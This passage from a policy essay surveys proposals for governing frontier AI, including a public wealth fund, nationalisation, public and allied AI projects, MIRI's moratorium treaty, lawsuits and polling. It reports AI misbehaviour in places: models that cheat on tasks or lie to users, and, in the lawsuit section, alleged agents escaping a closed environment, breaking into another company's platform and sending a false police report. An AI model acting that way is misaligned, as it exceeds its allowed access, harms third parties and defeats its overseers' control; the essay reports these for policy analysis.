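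Anthropic is far from being able to pay its share. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at its share sale, so the fund's half would be worth $750 billion, and the fund would owe the public $37.5 billion a year on it. Because the fund would receive only half of any dividend, Anthropic would have to pay out $75 billion a year, more than its annual sales of about $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Bernie Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies do not yet make a profit. Half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI together are worth only about $1.2 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from other businesses, such as chipmakers, some of which make large profits.

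His office also says that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, will bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the yearly payment would still shrink. Alaska, which pays its residents a dividend from an oil fund, paid each of them $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

### Would the fund want to slow AI down?

Bernie Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down". Whether the fund would use that ability depends on what its managers count as a gain. In the earlier example, testing cuts the company's profit from $1 billion to $600 million and the expected cost to others from $3 billion to $500 million.

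| Owner, and what it counts | Release without tests | Release with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Private shareholders, counting profit | $1 billion | $600 million |
| Fund with half the shares, counting its own returns | $500 million | $300 million |
| Fund with half the shares, counting returns and harm to the public | Loss of $2.5 billion | Loss of $200 million |
| Full public owner, counting profit and harm to the public | Loss of $2 billion | $100 million |

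A fund that counts only its own returns would make the same choice as a private shareholder. A fund that also counts the harm would block both the untested release and the tested one. It would block the tested release even though that release is worth $100 million to society as a whole, because the public would bear all the remaining risk but get only half the profit. A full public owner that counted the harm would run the tests and go ahead with the release.

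Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders expect the fund to be run mainly for returns. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published in June 2026, they argue that a government with a large holding in the chipmaker Nvidia would be as eager as any private investor for the company to sell chips. It would have a reason to loosen regulations, suppress competition and push AI into places where it does not belong. They cite Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, this has not made the companies greener, and dependence on oil money has held back the government's climate policy. They also criticise American public pension funds for putting their duty to earn money ahead of using their shares for the public good.

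The comparison with pension funds does not apply very well to the bill, because the commission would have no duty to maximise returns. The pressure to protect returns would come from voters, who elect the politicians who choose the commissioners. If a slowdown cut the value of AI companies by a fifth, everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $200. Voters would not exert this pressure before the payments began, so the commission might find it easier to be cautious in the fund's early years.

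Another difficulty is a little-noticed clause that bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. Such clauses normally protect customers from a common owner who would raise prices. Although the public would own half of every large American developer, the clause would probably also stop the fund from setting a common rule for them, such as telling OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business to delay their next models together. Congress could still impose a slowdown by law, as it already can without public ownership.

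### Stakes that share the money without the control

Other proposals offer the public a financial return and little else. President Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry. His administration already owns part of other companies. Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker recount in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that the administration demanded 10% of the chipmaker Intel when it replaced an earlier grant, and has since announced deals with more than two dozen companies. By July the Intel stake was worth five times its purchase price, which is a good return for taxpayers but doesn't show whether Intel now behaves differently.

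OpenAI has suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, including those who own no shares. Anthropic has also proposed national funds with stakes in AI, and Bernie Sanders's bill quotes it as saying that such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has mentioned taxing AI companies to support people who lose their work. Sanders told reporters that OpenAI's idea does not go far enough, because the public also needs "the ability to stand up and say no".

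A small stake would not pay much either. The 5% of OpenAI that the company has reportedly discussed would be worth about $43 billion at its June valuation, or $125 for each American. If a fund paid out 5% of that every year, each person would get about $6.

Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders think AI billionaires are open to such plans because they expect a government that holds shares to give them favourable policy in return. If they are right, a non-voting stake may be the worst arrangement for safety, since it would give the government a reason to protect the companies but no new way to restrain them. Its defenders can reply that the stake was never meant to give the government control, and that spreading the profits is worthwhile on its own.

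### The argument for full ownership

Full public ownership would let the public choose what an AI laboratory works on, rather than only restrict its products. Charles Jennings made the strongest claim for nationalisation in the title of a 2023 Politico article, *There's Only One Way to Control AI: Nationalization*. The title overstates the case, since the American government restricted access to Fable 5 without owning a share in Anthropic.

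In June, Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders opposed relying on a public stake, but in August they supported full public ownership if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that the business may never be profitable. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a better one appears. The leading models are similar, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. If investors lose patience, the companies could collapse even though many people find their products useful.

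They would then divide each company in two. National laboratories would develop the models under the supervision of Congress, and local or regional utilities would run them, as utilities now supply water and power. The laboratories would no longer repeat each other's training runs to impress investors, and could decide how much to train by weighing the cost against the public benefit. Researchers would earn civil service salaries, and executives and investors would get no generous payout.

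This is consistent with their objection to a public stake, because a government agency has no share price and officials would not have to choose between a safer model and a more valuable holding. The plan's main weakness is its cost. Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders note that Congress oversees about $200 billion of research and development, but Anthropic alone has computing commitments of roughly $110 billion a year until the end of 2030. A public laboratory could save most of that by training less, but it would then fall behind private and Chinese rivals. Anthropic also does not meet the condition that Schneier and Sanders set, since its share sale in November broke records. OpenAI's flat revenue and large deficit make it the likelier candidate.

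In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for public ownership without waiting for a collapse. Ackerman attacks Anthropic's draft bill, which would let regulators block a model if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. People outside the companies cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to inflate the share price. Ackerman argues that the owners are unfit in either case, because they are building something monstrous or committing fraud.

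Ackerman (2026) clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, after some readers took the column for a bailout plan. Ackerman treats this as a question of sovereignty, arguing that a democratic state cannot leave a weapon of mass destruction in private hands, and proposes using the Defense Production Act. That law mainly lets a president make companies put government orders first, which is far less than taking their shares. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

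The argument about private weapons is a better reason to take AI away from its present owners than to keep building it. If Hubinger's 10% estimate is roughly right, the government would take on the danger along with the company, and the danger would fall only if the new managers worked more carefully or stopped. Someone who takes that estimate literally may therefore think a moratorium makes more sense than public ownership.

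### Public AI and the Swiss model

Governments can also build AI without nationalizing a company. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Nicholas Vincent, David Bau and colleagues (2023) argue that a government that builds AI learns things it cannot learn by writing rules, such as what training costs, where models fail and which safeguards work, and that this makes it a better regulator. Citizens can also take part more easily, because anyone can try a public model and complain about it, while drafting regulations is technical work for a few specialists.

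Joshua Tan, Nicholas Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that regulation is "essential, but it is not sufficient". A rule can stop a company from doing harm, but it cannot make the company offer a good model in a language with few speakers or keep a free service running. Tan and colleagues cite Alibaba, which withdrew the free version of a coding tool in April 2026. They want public money to pay for running models as well as training them, because a model that anyone may download is of little use to people who cannot afford the computers to run it.

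Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders prefer this approach over a public stake. They compare it to a public option in health care, a government plan that private insurers would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a large language model that researchers at Swiss universities built with appropriately licensed training data and an existing public supercomputer that runs on renewable energy. Apertus is far more transparent than the leading commercial models and complies better with European rules, including those on copyright. Schneier and Sanders concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tests of ability.

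Switzerland kept the cost of Apertus down by using university staff and a machine it had already paid for, so the full price is hard to separate from ordinary research spending. OpenEuroLLM, a larger European project involving 20 institutions, gives a clearer idea of scale. It has more than 10 million hours of processor time on four public supercomputers. At $3 an hour, that would be worth about $30 million, which Anthropic takes in every four hours. Tan and colleagues, some of whom receive OpenEuroLLM funding, call the quality of its early models "unremarkable" beside Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. They attribute part of the gap to Europe spreading its computing power over many small national projects.

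Public money has done better on narrower tasks. LAION, a nonprofit that uses public supercomputers, trained models that connect text with images or sound, and people downloaded its sound model 14 million times in one month. This suggests that public developers can reach the frontier in a field where doing so costs less.

The weakness of general-purpose public models matters because a public option puts pressure on private companies only if customers would consider switching. Vincent and colleagues warn that public AI has to be good or "risk irrelevance", although government staff would learn from even a mediocre model and scientists could examine it freely. A public model would do very little to slow a race at the frontier if it were weak, and might add another competitor if it were strong.

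### A project shared among allies

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Futurism reported that Altman did not think nationalisation "super likely" on the current path.

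In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, outlines a plan for the United States, the leading Western companies, and allies such as Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to carry out frontier training together at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot, increase the investment if it worked, and then bring in the remaining private projects. Belfield ranks this plan against private and purely national projects.

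| Quality | Private companies | One nation | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, but the reasons behind them are useful. Companies hurry because of competitors, shareholders and limited cash, and they do not pay for the harm they cause others. A national project would give that harm more weight. It could also frighten other countries into racing or even threatening conflict, and it would concentrate power in one government. Belfield thinks several democracies would check one another and have a clearer lead over their rivals, so they could take more time. The plan would not end competition with China, though its last stage involves agreements with adversaries.

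Allies would contribute key parts of the chip supply chain as well as money. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and most of the best chips come from TSMC in Taiwan. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending, which are also risks for a joint AI project.

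The case for pooling money depends on training becoming too expensive for companies. Belfield put the cost of a frontier training run in 2024 at $10–100 million and thought it could reach $10–100 billion within a decade. Investors have so far covered the rising costs, so governments would have to persuade companies to give up their independence even though those companies can still raise money.

### Legal and economic objections

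The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Critics have called Bernie Sanders's plan unconstitutional on this ground. His bill describes the transfer of shares as a tax, and governments do not compensate people for taxes. A court would have to decide whether requiring a company to hand over half of its shares, with voting rights, is really a tax.

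If the government had to pay $7 trillion for the shares and borrowed the money at 4%, it would owe $280 billion a year in interest. That would leave $70 billion of the planned $350 billion, or about $200 a person. Ackerman's proposed seizure without payment would be even more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The August plan by Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders is the least vulnerable, because the shares of a failed company are worth very little.

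Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) answers the complaint that public ownership is unfair by arguing that executives who predict enormous harm to other people's livelihoods can hardly object to losing part of their companies. This may persuade voters, but it would not settle the constitutional question.

Free-market critics worry more about innovation. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as public stakes. Thierer sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work. He argues that once the state is an owner, officials have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, with no good way to know. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has attacked the Intel deal as state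 capitalism.

Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. They accept that government technology projects are often slow and badly managed, and suggest spreading the work over several institutions. Their examples are good evidence that governments can invent things, but weaker evidence that a government could take over a fast-moving company and keep its staff, especially on civil service pay. Thierer's objection applies most strongly to a single national laboratory and least to public AI, which leaves private competitors free to try something else.

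Critics quoted in The Center Square predict that companies would move abroad to escape the 50% tax in Bernie Sanders's bill. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters on paper while its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States, but it could not stop engineers from starting new companies in London or Singapore.

The state would also be both owner and regulator. If Congress passed a licensing law as well as Bernie Sanders's bill, a government that refused to license a $1 billion release would cost its own fund $500 million. Putting the regulator and the fund in separate agencies would help, but both would answer to the same president and Congress. Wilkins and Tucker argue that critics of public shareholding overlook the more basic question of whether the public will have any say in how a few companies remake work and public life. Thierer would use broad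 taxes and general rules instead. Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, who share few of Thierer's politics, also favour taxing AI companies over a public stake. Taxes would answer the fairness claim but leave the same people deciding what to build.

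## The case for a moratorium

Advocates of a moratorium think that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, and that the world should not build it until somebody does. Regulation gives a company a reason to be careful, and public ownership puts different people in charge of the company, but either change helps only if careful people would know how to build superintelligence safely.

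### The argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made the most detailed case for a moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty and the reasons for it. Its argument is summarized below.

1. Nobody can yet make a superintelligent system reliably safe.
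2. A failure could be irreversible.
3. Fines and new owners change people's motives but do not supply the missing knowledge.
4. Development should therefore stop somewhere short of superintelligence until that knowledge exists.

The claim that nobody knows how to do this starts from how developers make AI models. A training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than engineers writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to say why the model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues add that developers have yet to solve much easier problems. Users still find wordings that get models to do what their developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users.

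These failures show that current methods are unreliable. They are weaker evidence of how hard the problem will be with superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues do not claim to have proof on that point. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. MIRI's researchers think the risk is higher than 10%, but argue that 10% would be enough to justify a moratorium, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely.

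Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying accidents and correcting the design. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in AI systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, which would leave nobody to correct the design.

In the earlier example, effective tests existed, and the debate was about how to get a company to run them. Advocates of a halt think nobody has such tests for superintelligence, so even a company with perfect motives could not run them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that it would make little difference whether the United States or China built a misaligned superintelligence first.

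The argument also assumes that developers could get there fairly soon, because there would be no hurry to halt something a century away.

### Which step each rival rejects

Ted Chiang rejects the assumption about timing because he finds runaway self-improvement implausible. Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders see most of the danger in how companies and governments use AI, which a halt to research would not change.

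Robert Armstrong compares AI with explosives and prefers liability, but liability works only if courts still exist after an accident, as they do after an explosion. Supporters of liability can also dispute the third step by arguing that a company that stood to lose its whole value in an accident would pay researchers to find the missing knowledge. Barnett and Scher accept that the problem can probably be solved, but think it may take decades, and a company racing its competitors cannot wait that long.

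Supporters of a joint public project dispute the third step differently. Haydn Belfield's allied project would have no competitor close behind it, so its staff could learn how to make AI safe while they built it. A central disagreement in the debate is whether people can learn enough about safety without building more capable systems. Some developers hope that AI itself will do much of the research on alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to do so would already be dangerous. Researchers would also have to trust the systems they used, or find a way to get honest work out of systems they did not trust.

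People who oppose special limits on AI often say that society can build defences against it, as it does against other dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues doubt that these would be ready in time. They cite biological weapons, where attack may be much cheaper than protection.

The AI Futures Project accepts nearly all of the argument for a moratorium but recommends capping the risk and continuing development, because it expects China to catch up if American developers stop alone. It disagrees with MIRI mostly about whether other countries would stop too.

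### What the proposals would stop, and until when

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, and developers have long since surpassed GPT-4. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty and an international agency that would approve large training runs.

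In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill in Congress to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders, who also supports public ownership, warned in September that once AI surpasses human intelligence it "could escape our control" (Common Dreams).

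Some politicians want to halt the construction of data centres. Josh Hawley has a plan to do so, and Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new ones.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would have to stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, at first voluntarily | The passing of at least six months |
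| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general AI systems | Every country, through a treaty | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China, and eventually all countries | A long record of solving alignment problems, among other conditions |
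| Data-centre halts | New construction | Builders in one country, state or town | Varies; for Hawley, companies supplying their own power |

A halt with a fixed length is easier to accept, but six months might have passed without anybody learning how to make the next model safe. The halts in the later proposals would last until certain conditions are met, which fits the argument better and makes them open-ended. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how to tell a project to build superintelligence from one to build a better assistant.

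Halts on data-centre construction fit the argument least well. Companies could keep training models in their existing centres, and a local halt may only move construction elsewhere. A national halt would still slow the growth of computing power, and it appeals to people who care more about their electricity bills than about superintelligence.

### How MIRI's agreement would work

MIRI's draft agreement would limit things that inspectors can count, to avoid arguments about what qualifies as superintelligence. The first is the number of calculations used to train a model. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

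The limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. Anyone can already download both models. Bernie Sanders's wealth fund bill uses a threshold ten times higher. The ban would let people keep using existing models, and the draft has exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

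Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, so nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> calculations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without needing permission. A single advance can also bring a sudden drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the limits useful. They estimate that only thousands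 or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The United States and China would be the first members of a council that ran the agreement. Scher and colleagues want both countries included because they think an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. Members would press holdouts with export controls and sanctions, and could disrupt a project if those failed. Whether members could enforce the agreement is a separate question from whether it would be desirable.

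The restrictions might last for decades. Before lifting them, governments could require years of success in solving alignment problems, expert agreement on which methods work, controls on misuse, and a single development project that the whole world could monitor. They could also require solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power.

Scher and colleagues admit that the world would give up useful AI during a moratorium, that the United States would lose its lead, and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think the danger of dictatorship is greater without an agreement, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That comparison holds only if someone can control it, which MIRI considers unlikely.

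Barnett and Scher ask unconvinced governments only to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, inspectors and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, without deciding now to use it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably support this. Timing is difficult because researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Scher and colleagues also warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Anthropic has told investors that it is working towards such models.

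### Why advocates distrust regulation and national projects

Advocates of a halt argue that ordinary regulation lets the race continue with official approval, because laws such as California's allow every company to build its next model as long as it files its reports. They also object that liability and incident reporting take effect only after somebody has been hurt, and that companies influence the rules, as Anthropic tried to do with its own draft bill.

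Barnett and Scher also object that a rule allowing progress but banning misaligned systems would require a reliable way to identify those systems, and they say none exists. An inspector could therefore follow a licensing law perfectly and still approve a dangerous model.

Barnett and Scher compare four paths. In the *light-touch* path, private companies continue much as they do now. In a *US national project*, the government takes control and races to build superintelligence before other countries. Under a *threat of sabotage*, the great powers hold one another back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. The fourth path is a global halt. Barnett and Scher rate each path on four dangers, including "lock-in", a lasting bad outcome such as a worldwide dictatorship.

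| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The national project scores better than private companies on misuse, because a government could guard its models more closely, but it does worse on war and lock-in. Barnett and Scher list seven ways for it to fail, including a Chinese lead, the theft of dangerous models, war, misalignment and a seizure of power at home. Russia might threaten nuclear war to stop it, or China might sabotage its data centres. Even if the government avoided all that, its staff would be in a hurry and so less likely to notice that a system is misaligned. The project would have one advantage for supporters of a halt, which is that a government that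 had already brought all the developers together would find it easier to stop them.

These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt, and the comparison leaves out some of the strongest alternatives. The light-touch path is much closer to the present situation than to a full licensing law such as the MONITOR bill. The national project is a race for dominance, so its poor score is weak evidence against Belfield's allied project or the publicly owned laboratories that Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders describe. Barnett and Scher also rate only a halt that works. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback but do not count it as a danger, although a halt that broke down could leave governments racing in secret.

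### The lawsuit against five developers

No legislature had passed a halt to AI development when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

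The nonprofits are making unusual use of California's unfair-competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. People mostly use it against things like misleading advertisements. It appeals to the nonprofits because a judge can order a company to stop a practice, and because "unlawful" covers breaches of other laws, which plaintiffs can then bring into the case. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as their computers. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property of their own, so the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

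Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses people in general ability
- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that could slip out of the control of the companies that made them

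The plaintiffs have the most evidence for the hacking. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly closed environment, reached the internet and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. The plaintiffs also allege that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

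For the larger dangers, they rely on the companies' own statements. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that warning is right, compulsory insurance could not cover the worst case at any premium. But a judge can more easily stop a company from doing something that has already caused harm than from building something its chief executive fears. The hacking could justify an order for better containment without justifying a ban on new models.

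Even if the lawsuit succeeded completely, the order would bind only the five defendants. Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer could continue, so the order would be far from a rule that applies to all developers.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that several states are also asking courts for limits. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight other states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want an order barring self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If MIRI is right that nobody can yet ensure this, the order would amount to a moratorium on OpenAI's work on self-improving models.

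AI companies also risk being sued if they agree to slow down. A lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of breaking antitrust law by making such an agreement at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A halt ordered by Congress would remove that risk, so even a company willing to slow down has a reason to prefer a law.

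### What the public supports

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but the share who want to stop it depends heavily on the question. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, has collected figures from a 2025 poll with several questions about halting AI. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers a 2025 Axios and Harris poll that offered only two choices.

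| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Companies should get AI right even if progress is slower, rather than rush and risk mistakes | 77% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing "too fast", rather than "about right" or "too slow" | 64% |
| Poll cited by Public Citizen, 2025 | There should be an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| The same poll | Developers should halt expert-level AI until it is proven controllable and safe | 40% |
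| The same poll | Nobody should ever develop expert-level AI | 17% |

The Axios Harris question produced the largest majority, but the other option was to rush and risk mistakes, which few people would choose. The question was also about companies' priorities and did not mention a ban. The AP-NORC question is more neutral because it included a middle answer, which 27% chose. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want stricter tests or a slower pace without wanting a halt.

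Support for a halt varied between questions in the 2025 poll. An "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe got 64%. When people could choose among several policies for expert-level AI, 57% opposed building it under present conditions: 40% would wait for proof that it is safe, and 17% would never allow it. Only 5% wanted AI developed "as quickly as possible". Most opponents of expert-level AI therefore want a halt with conditions for ending it, as the Statement on Superintelligence demands.

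Almost three-quarters of people in that poll also supported regulating AI like medicines, with extensive testing before release. Since 64% supported a pause, more than a third must have supported both. Many voters evidently see regulation and a halt as compatible.

Polls on the more dramatic proposals also find majorities. The September article on the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar reported support from 68% of voters, and another that month reported that 63% of Americans fear that AI could end humanity (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)). But in a third September poll, only half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*). Oddly, this makes a pause more popular than the view that AI is moving too fast, probably because the polls used different samples and wordings and many people support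 a pause mainly as a precaution.

None of the answers in the table mentions lost medical advances or a Chinese lead. Support for a pause would probably be lower if the question mentioned these risks, particularly among Republicans, who are more likely than Democrats to call competition with other countries highly important. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

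The wording of poll questions would matter even more if the Statement on Superintelligence became law, because "strong public buy-in" is one of its two conditions for ending the prohibition. Officials who used polls to judge buy-in could reach different conclusions depending on whether the question mentioned the risks of superintelligence or its benefits.

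## Whether profit or the race drives the risk: what economic models show

In the earlier example of a single company deciding on a release, a law making it pay in full for the harm it caused was enough to make it run the tests. Under the same law, a company with competitors would still risk losing the market to a rival while it waited. Economists and other researchers have built models that help separate these two problems, unpaid harm and competition, and estimate how much danger would remain if only one were solved.

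### A race without a profit motive

These models go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working properly and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

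A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. When nobody knows how capable any team is, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1, at which teams take every precaution. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

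The result does not depend on the reward being money. Universities or armies that hated losing to each other would behave the same way, so replacing investors with public owners would not help if the new owners were just as hostile to their rivals.

If the two enemy teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

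Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also reacted to their opponent's last move. A game is a poor model of how a company's board makes decisions, but the result suggests that competition affects how much risk people take, beyond their general attitude to risk.

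### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes two reasons for a developer to hurry. The first is that it ignores the losses of its rivals, whom a catastrophe would also destroy, which economists call an externality. The second is that developers are in a contest, and arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

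The model covers the transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The risk of catastrophe is higher when AI is more capable or is improving quickly, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. Delay lowers the risk because researchers know more about safety by the time AI reaches each new level of capability.

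Gan adds up the risk over time into a *cumulative hazard*. A hazard of 1% a month comes to 12% over a year, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe, since the catastrophe can happen only once. A racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of developers, which is 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less money is worth if it arrives a month later. Gan uses 0.25%.
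- κ (kappa) is the strength of the contest, meaning how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a lead of one year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π (pi) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Here it is 0.5, and it has nothing to do with circles.

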